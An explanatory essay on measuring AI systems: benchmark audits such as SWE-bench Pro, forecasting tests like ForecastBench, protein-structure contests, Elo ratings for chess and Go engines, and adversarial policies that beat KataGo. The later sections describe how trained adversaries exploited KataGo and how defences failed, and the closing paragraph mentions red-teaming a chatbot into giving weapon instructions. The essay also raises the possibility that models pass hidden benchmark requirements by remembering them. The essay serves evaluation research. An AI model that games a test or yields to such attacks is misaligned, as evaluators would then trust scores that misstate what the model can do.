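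OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the test) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that the filter passed did not get the deeper review, so any broken tasks it missed would raise the figure.

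OpenAI's models compete on this test, so an outside check is valuable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The two results are closer than they look because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. Without the tasks where that was the main fault, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

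Those counts imply a maximum score of about 75–77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either the reviewers called some solvable tasks broken, or the model met hidden requirements by guessing or remembering them.

Lenient tests are easy to overlook because nobody complains when a fix passes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for them in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It paid four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that the automated grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes, but maintainers also reject working code for poor style, so not every rejection points to an error in the tests.

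### An audit of 168 tests

Reviews like these take too much expert time to repeat for every test. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, files and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 tests. The model reported at least one major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable as written, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

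The 25.7% figure also counts ambiguous instructions and missing software, so the rate of wrong answer keys is much lower. In mathematics, 13.2% of tasks had a major issue, and 65% of those issues were in the instructions. Wrong answers and faulty grading therefore affected perhaps 4% or 5% of mathematics tasks. In medical and safety tests, more than 40% of tasks had major issues. Wang and colleagues attribute the problems in safety tests mainly to complicated grading, including unreliable AI judges and incomplete rubrics.

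The auditor raises false alarms and misses real faults. People who checked 56 of its major findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently corrected 21 issues that could serve as a comparison, and an earlier version of Claude found 14 of them. False alarms raise the overall estimate and missed faults lower it, so 25.7% is a rough figure.

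Human reviewers had also missed those 21 issues before release, although Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that they spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because experts don't notice when a task leaves out things they take for granted about their own field.

### Models flag, experts decide

In the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, AI found suspicious items and people decided which were faulty. Similarly, the Stanford researchers looked for questions that unusually many models failed, had a language model explain what might be wrong with them, and passed the results to human reviewers. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of the questions they flagged across nine tests had a demonstrable flaw.

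Flagging suspect items first saves experts a lot of time. If 5% of a test's items are faulty, an expert who checks items at random has to read 20, on average, to find one fault. With flags that are right 84% of the time, the average falls to about 1.2. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, having five engineers review each of the 286 flagged tasks comes to 1,430 reviews, compared with 3,655 for the full set. Each review can also be quicker, since it is usually easier to check a specific objection, such as a missing case in step four, than to solve a research problem from scratch.

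Correcting an answer key can inflate scores if reviewers check only the items that a model fails. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, but the key wrongly rejects 40 of its right answers and wrongly accepts 40 of its wrong ones. These errors cancel out, so the model still scores 900. Reviewers who check its failures will find the 40 wrongly rejected answers and raise the score to 940, but they won't see the 40 wrong answers that the key accepted. Each correction is justified, but the score is now four percentage points too high.

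Reviewing only the items that one model failed can favour that model over others. If reviewers check model A's failures, they correct the items on which A lost marks unfairly. Model B benefits from those corrections only where it also gave the right answer, and any marks it lost unfairly on items that A passed are not restored. A developer that audits a test using its own model's failures can therefore improve that model's ranking even if every correction is valid.

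Higher scores after an audit are weak evidence that the audit was right. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks with reported issues raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, but removing almost any group of tasks that models often fail would also raise the average. The human checks are more convincing because reviewers fully confirmed 23 of the 25 major issues they sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

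The AI auditor can introduce another bias if it shares the tested models' mistakes. It will then flag correct keys as wrong when they contradict a common misconception and approve wrong keys that match the misconception. A confident explanation can also sway experts, and OpenAI had its engineers form their own opinion of each task before seeing the AI's analysis.

An auditor can measure most of these problems by also having experts check a random sample of unflagged items, including ones that models pass. If the experts find no faults in 100 such items, the fault rate among unflagged items is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. For a 1,000-item test with 300 flagged items, experts would check 400 items instead of 300.

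### Errors in the audits themselves

An audit is also software, and its bugs can produce convincing results. Li, Fan and Zhuang's *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents this in their own work. They reworded questions from five safety tests to see whether the scores of two small open models changed only when the meaning did. Their audit did not check the answer keys.

One set of rewordings never reached the scoring program, which made the models look perfectly stable. In another case, the answer extractor could read only 44% of a model's responses and counted the rest as wrong. One model's 99% score on a test of social stereotypes seemed to show that it was fair, but it scored that high because the program had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. The bug most relevant to correcting answer keys appeared while the team was repairing an earlier one. It produced plausible numbers,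 and the team noticed it only when they inspected the raw scores.

Li and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply beyond this small case. Still, people who correct an answer key can also introduce new errors, and readers can't tell from the corrected score whether they did. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found, how they found it, what they changed and how much this affected the result.

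So far, most audits have been one-off projects by people who had a reason to doubt a test. The Stanford team told Stanford HAI that test makers mostly accept the need for better measurements but are often reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep. In October 2026 Epoch AI started a more regular programme, Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on the quality of tests. Epoch labels each test as verified, flawed or lacking enough information, and has labelled SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

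A reader who sees the "flawed" label can at least discount the score. But Epoch AI also makes tests, with funding from a developer whose models it ranks, so outsiders need to confirm its verdicts on its own tests. That is hard for FrontierMath because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the 338 remaining problems. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data but prevents most mathematicians from checking them.

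## Can later events supply the labels?

When a later event labels a model's forecast, no expert has to know more than the model, and the answer can't have been in its training data. But the labels come late, and evaluators need far more questions than they might expect, because many outcomes depend on the same few events.

### How ForecastBench gets its labels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gets its labels with almost no human work. Every night, software collects questions from nine sources (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Four are websites where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five are databases, and the software fills in templates to turn their entries into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

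In the original design, the software drew 1,000 questions from this bank every two weeks. It fixed the set ten days before the forecasts were due and recorded each question's *freeze value*, the market price or database figure on that day. Developers received the questions 24 hours before the deadline, too late for people to answer them all by hand.

The software then looks up the outcomes. Each database question asks for up to eight forecasts, for dates between seven days and ten years ahead. A market question gets its label when the website announces the result. Until then, the leaderboard compares the forecast with the website's latest crowd forecast, which is only a proxy for a gold label.

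Comparing the models with people takes the most work. In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters* (people with a long record of accurate forecasts) answered samples from a set of 200 questions. The superforecasters spent nine days on theirs.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so evaluators can't just count correct answers. ForecastBench uses the *Brier score*:

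Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a strike will end by Friday, the score is 0.04 if the strike ends by then and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

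The first term comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't remove it. The second term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate.

Chance makes each label weak evidence. Suppose every event on a test has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 80%. The better forecaster's expected score is lower by 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a variance of 0.0084. By the formula used earlier to compare two models, detecting the gap takes about 660 unrelated questions, even though the worse forecaster is off by ten percentage points every time. On small tests, the worse forecaster often gets the better score. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with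 50 questions.

### Where models stand against the best human forecasters

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was given the freeze values, which on market questions are human forecasts. The best model without them scored 0.136.

Two years later, the gap had mostly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time.

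This comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the newer systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human results do not change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know what the database questions look like and can prepare for them. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections are sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would address the first objection.

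Another difficulty is that a system can score well by copying. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis not formally reviewed, examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. It uses the leaderboard's current scale, on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Submitting the freeze value unchanged would score about 71. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the freeze value and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

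Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, each beating the price on a test without that correction. The claim of parity may well be right, but on these questions both sides started from a crowd's forecast and added little to it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring only what a system adds to the crowd's forecast, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

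### Tournaments and markets

Metaculus avoids the copying problem in its FutureEval tournaments by hiding its expert forecasters' predictions from the AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, it compared a team of ten of these experts, called Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

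The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the Pros, compared with 20 points a year earlier, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points the following season, again in the Pros' favour. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval under that name in February, it projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

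Neither 2026 result shows which team is better. The 95% interval for the spring gap ran from 4.87 points in the Pros' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. With that much variation between questions, reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 unrelated questions, nearly 17 times as many as the teams shared.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the final result by someone who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. The winner of a large contest has usually been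 lucky as well as good. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs finishing in the top five, unless they made the same lucky guesses.

Betting real money tests whether a forecaster knows more than the crowd, because a forecaster who copies the price earns nothing. FutureSearch, the company that came fifth in the Cup, had a $100,000 portfolio that gained 6% on the prediction market Kalshi between June and September. That is encouraging, but a few well-timed bets could produce the same gain. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but stories like it reach the press because the trader won. A fair test would have to name the traders in advance and include those who lost.

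### Late, doubtful and unavailable verdicts

ForecastBench needs about 50 days of forecasts before it can rank a model reliably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to join the leaderboard on 20 October. That early ranking is based on questions that resolve quickly. The ten-year forecasts from the first round cannot be labelled until 2034, when hardly anyone will still use the models that made them.

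Tournaments are even slower. Metaculus ran its spring tournament from January to April 2026 and published the analysis in September. Its best in-house bot used GPT-5.1, but by September OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

The need for quick labels also affects which questions evaluators ask. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises existing tests for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Such questions are easy to generate and resolve, but a model that answers them well may still be bad at predicting wars or recessions.

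People can also disagree about the outcome of an event. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly announced results that were mistaken or controversial. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated method that resolved between 1% and 5% of questions wrongly. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect forecaster who always says 0% or 100% gets a Brier score of 0.03 instead of zero. That is larger than the 0.026 gap between the superforecasters and the best model in 2024. Database figures can change too, so ForecastBench keeps updating its labels to match the latest data.

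A conditional question, such as what a tax cut would do to employment, gets a label only if the condition comes true. If the condition has a 10% chance, an evaluator needs ten such questions, on average, to get one label. Even if parliament passes the cut and employment rises, the cut may not be the cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test. Evaluators can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other even when no label will ever arrive.

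### Linked outcomes

A single election or pandemic can decide hundreds of questions at once. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in 20 groups of 50, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for effective sample size, the test is worth

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93 unrelated questions

Detecting the forecaster who was ten points off would then take more than 7,000 questions rather than 660. Writing ten times as many questions about the same 20 subjects would hardly help, because 10,000 questions in groups of 500 provide only about as much information as 99 independent questions. The evaluator needs more subjects or has to wait for new events.

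Automatic question generation makes this easy to overlook. Half of the 6,435 questions in ForecastBench's original bank came from one database of conflicts and protests, although the organisers reduce the imbalance by drawing equally from each source. The software could also combine questions into more than six million pairs, such as whether two events would both happen. These pairs test whether a model understands how events are related, but the same 6,435 outcomes settle all of them.

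Linked outcomes also reward gambling. Suppose 50 questions about American policy all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who honestly answers 50% each time scores 0.25. A second forecaster assumes one party will win and answers 90% or 10% to match, which scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. The gambler's average is 0.41, much worse than 0.25, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If several entrants gamble on different parties, one of them always comes first.

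Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking, which gives better evidence but lengthens the delay.

### Why past events are a poor shortcut

Researchers often avoid the wait for labels by *backtesting*, which means asking a model about past events while trying to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. Paleka and colleagues show that the answers can leak to the model in several ways.

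The most obvious way a model could already know an outcome is through its training data. Developers publish a date after which a model should know nothing, but they intend it as a rough guide for users. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the date for a version of GPT-4o. When researchers told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. An evaluator can avoid this doubt by using only events from after the model's release, but few such events will have happened if the model is new.

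Search engines can also leak later information. Web pages change without getting a new date, and a current search engine ranks old pages by what later became important. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. Removing dates from the material doesn't solve this either because, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, a model may still have the outcome stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

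Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model given the question in a 2025 backtest can infer that she didn't, because the question would still be open if she were alive. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another.

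Questions written afterwards from news reports can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak programs could correctly answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions by exploiting such clues.

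Paleka and colleagues don't claim that leaks explain any particular published result. Backtests can still help developers compare two versions of a system, and forecasting companies use them for that. But a leak may raise one version's score more than the other's, so developers need new events to confirm the improvement.

### Letting experiments grade the answers

Experiments can supply labels on a schedule. Biologists have used them this way since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years. The organisers ask for proteins from laboratories that have measured, or will soon measure, the proteins' three-dimensional shapes but have not published them. Entrants receive only the sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of each protein, and predict its shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

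The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is about the width of an atom). In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100.

CASP gets expensive labels at little cost because laboratories measure the proteins for their own research. The wait is also short because the measurements are finished or nearly finished when the competition starts. First Proof does the same with unpublished theorems, but people still have to grade the proofs. CASP depends on laboratories being willing to delay publication. Its labels are also imperfect, so when a prediction scores above about 90, a remaining mismatch can come from the measurement as easily as from the prediction.

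If no laboratory is already doing the experiment, the evaluator has to pay for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but those tests can't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

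The trial's main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

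The trial had only nine successes, so its main comparison could hardly have shown a different result. To reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The trial already involved 39 four-hour sessions, which would have totaled nearly 24,000 hours of work if everyone had attended them all. That total is almost six times the grading time for EuroExec, and the trial produced one label per person on the main outcome. The results apply to the models of mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, six months after the last session.

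## How are chess and Go programs rated beyond human strength?

Chess and Go programs play better than any person, but rating them takes no expert time because the rules determine who won each game. Developers can collect thousands of these results as labels overnight, paying only for the computing.

The label applies to the whole game, however. A program may lose after making sixty moves, and the result doesn't show which of them was the mistake. Developers can compare two candidate moves by having strong programs play a thousand games from each resulting position. This shows which move works better between those programs, but not necessarily which move is right.

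### The Elo formula

Rating lists usually summarise results with the *Elo rating*, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for human chess players. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. The formula also works in reverse, so a score of s implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) points.

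After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. With K = 20, a player who is 100 points ahead gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat. If the ratings predict results correctly, gains and losses cancel out over time.

The formula models how results depend on ratings, and real results can differ from it. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments between people, whose results did not match the official table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE). In March 2024 FIDE compressed its whole rating scale to make results match the table.

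### Testing a change to a program

Stockfish is a free chess program that regularly wins computer chess championships. The Stockfish project explains that when someone proposes a change to the program, a system called Fishtest sends the old and new versions to volunteers' computers, which play batches of games and upload the results. The games are very short. In one standard format, each side gets ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Playing Strength* says that the number of games matters more than their length, though programs sometimes rank differently at different speeds.

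Developers need many games partly because top programs of similar strength draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position. Suppose 90% of games end in draws and the better program wins 6% and loses 4%. It scores 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points. The variance of its score in a single game is

0.06 × 1² + 0.90 × 0.5² − 0.51² = 0.0249

Distinguishing a 51% score from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.0249 / 0.01², or roughly 2,000 games, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, as in the earlier comparisons of models. Only about 200 of those games have a winner. If the same programs never drew and the better one still won 60% of its games, it would lead by 70 rating points, and about 190 games would be enough.

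Developers often start games from openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each program plays every opening once from each side, so the advantage cancels out. If the favoured side wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and shows no difference between the programs. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how Fishtest analyses a program's total score from each pair of games, which can be 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2. This takes far fewer games than treating each result separately, for the same reason that comparing two language models takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones.

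The choice of openings also changes the size of the lead. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner's score of 58.5% is four standard errors above 50%, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only about 60 Elo points. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the lead would be about 390 points.

Fishtest saves more games by stopping a test as soon as the answer is clear. After each batch, it calculates how many times more likely the results would be if the change brought a certain gain than if it brought none. With a 5% risk of accepting a useless change and a 5% risk of rejecting one that brings the gain, the standard rule accepts the change when this ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A harmful change usually fails early, which leaves more computing time for the close cases. The thresholds account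 for repeated checking. An evaluator who checked an ordinary margin of error after every batch and stopped at the first significant lead would approve many useless changes.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the gains that Stockfish tests for. The test compares a gain of 2 points with no gain in short games, and 2.5 points with 0.5 in longer games. The points are in *normalised Elo*, which measures a lead relative to how much results vary, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the share of draws. When a developer wants to remove code, the test only has to show that the program has not become noticeably weaker.

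If 90% of games are draws, a fixed-length test needs about 24,000 games to detect a gain of 2 ordinary Elo points. If each side has ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, a game of sixty moves a side lasts at most 32 seconds, so 200 processors would finish the test in a little over an hour. The same number of expert labels, at the illustrative price of $500 each, would cost $12 million.

Many small gains in a chess engine's strength add up. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than version 17.

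### Ratings from different pools

The rating formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone would leave every prediction unchanged. Each list therefore has to choose a reference to fix its scale, and two lists with different players or methods can disagree. The chess programmer Larry Kaufman compared two lists of programs in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*. The lists roughly agree near 3,500 points, but for programs at the level of strong human amateurs, one list's ratings are about 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributes the gap to the software that calculates the ratings.

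A Stockfish rating above 4,000, which version 15.1 reached on some lists, therefore can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's FIDE rating. To connect the two scales, people would have to win or draw some games against the program. Against a program rated 1,000 points higher, a person's expected score is 0.3%, or one draw in about 160 games, so five draws would take around 800 games.

In Go, a handicap can make the contest closer. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by two games to one after starting each game with two extra stones on the board. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had suggested he might need six. Shin had put his chance of beating the program at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). At the start of the deciding game, AI analysis put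 his chance of winning at 99%, equivalent to a lead of 18.5 points. That estimate presumably assumed that he would play as well as a program.

Three games are too few to show which forecast was closer. The Wilson interval for two wins out of three runs from 21% to 94%, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had studied the program for months and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind. A stronger player usually needs such risks to overcome a handicap, so the match may understate KataGo's lead in even games.

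### Endgame tables as a partial oracle

Even a perfectly measured rating wouldn't show how far a program is from perfect play. If two programs draw every game, they may both be playing perfectly, or each may be making mistakes that the other can't exploit. For chess positions with few pieces, *endgame tables* can distinguish these cases because they list the result of every position under perfect play. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* describes them as an oracle.

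Programmers build endgame tablebases backwards, starting with every position in which one side is in checkmate and marking it as lost for that side. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The computer repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* describes the eight-piece set as still under construction.

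Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used three- and four-piece endgame tables to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In nine types of endgame, they tested it on every position where a wrong move could change the result, about 20.7 million in all. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

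They compared a network from early in training with one of the strongest available in 2021. Each network chose moves first by itself and then with a search of 400 simulations, in which the program explores possible continuations before moving. The totals over all nine endgames were:

| Program | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,062,448 | 10% |
| Weak network with search | 171,949 | 0.8% |
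| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.2% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

The strong network had a far higher self-play rating, 3,062 against 1,717, so the rating and the oracle rank the two networks in the same order. The table also provides an absolute measure, which no number of games could supply. With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions.

Performance was worse than that average in some types of position, generally the rare ones. For example, when one side has a queen and the other a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. The strong network without search went wrong in 2% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. Search corrected most of the mistakes but occasionally introduced new ones. In one position, the network alone chose a winning pawn move, while search selected a drawing king move until it had run well over 2,000 simulations.

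Haque and colleagues' figures don't give Leela's error rate in real games, because the tables include every legal arrangement of the pieces, however unlikely. The figures also provide little information about positions with thirty pieces, for which nobody has a table of correct results. Go players lack such a table even for small boards. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a large computer analysis of openings on a nine-by-nine board, about a quarter of the usual area. Most variations rated as draws in the previous edition stayed draws, but more computation changed the evaluations of some others a lot. Researchers can also test a chess program without a table by checking its evaluations of related positions for contradictions.

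### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Elo ratings assume that strength is a single number, so a player who beats a champion should also beat an amateur. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to amateurs.

The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't look inside it. Their program, the *adversary*, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

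The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points under the computer rules. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the attack with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Training against this repaired version produced a second adversary with a different method. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best people, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes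 over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo implies, by the Elo formula, that it is over 600 points stronger than KataGo. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating scale can rank the adversary consistently against all of them.

The weakness extended beyond one program and one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others used the same method against several leading programs besides KataGo.

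KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Games between similar programs would probably not reveal it, because both sides misjudge the same positions. Finding the weakness took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but more training brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences more thoroughly:

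- **More training on the attack.** They tested a KataGo network from May 2024, after well over a year of this training. A new adversary won 56% of its games by capturing a larger ring. Against a network from December 2023, another adversary won 91% at a lower search setting by an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained an adversary, then trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated the process. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but one more round of attack produced an adversary that won 42% of the time. Its training took 26% as much computing as the defended program's.
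- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. This program played at the level of top professionals, but a new adversary beat it in 78% of games.

The 56%, 42% and 78% all come from games in which the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move. The undefended KataGo lost more often even with far more search, so the defences helped. A separate adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. But all the defended programs still made blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid.

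The gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack may not be limited to Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The 28-point difference comes from a single training run against each program, so its size is uncertain.

### What carries over to other AI systems

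Ranking by direct competition works for other AI systems when the rules of a task determine a winner, such as when one program tries to break into a computer that another is defending. It is less useful for questions that have a right answer, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. A chess opponent also has a reason to look for mistakes and can prove one by winning, but a patient has no such way to prove that a treatment plan is bad. Websites such as LMArena rate chatbots by people's votes, but those votes record preferences, while the rules of chess determine who won.

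Partial oracles also exist outside games, such as Lean for formal proofs or a simulator for electronic circuit design. But an evaluator can't assume that a model's accuracy on the problems an oracle can check holds for other problems. Even among simple four-piece endgames, Leela's mistakes with search ranged from none when each side had a rook to one in about 11,000 positions when each side had a pawn.

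Adversarial testing may carry over best to other AI models, because people can often recognise a failure they could never have found. Hardly anyone can judge KataGo's ordinary moves, but a beginner can see that it has lost a huge group of stones. Similarly, an evaluator who gets a chatbot to give instructions for a dangerous weapon may recognise the failure without being better than the model at most tasks. If an attack leads a model to write a subtly false proof, the failure is much harder to recognise, so the evaluator needs an expert or a machine check.

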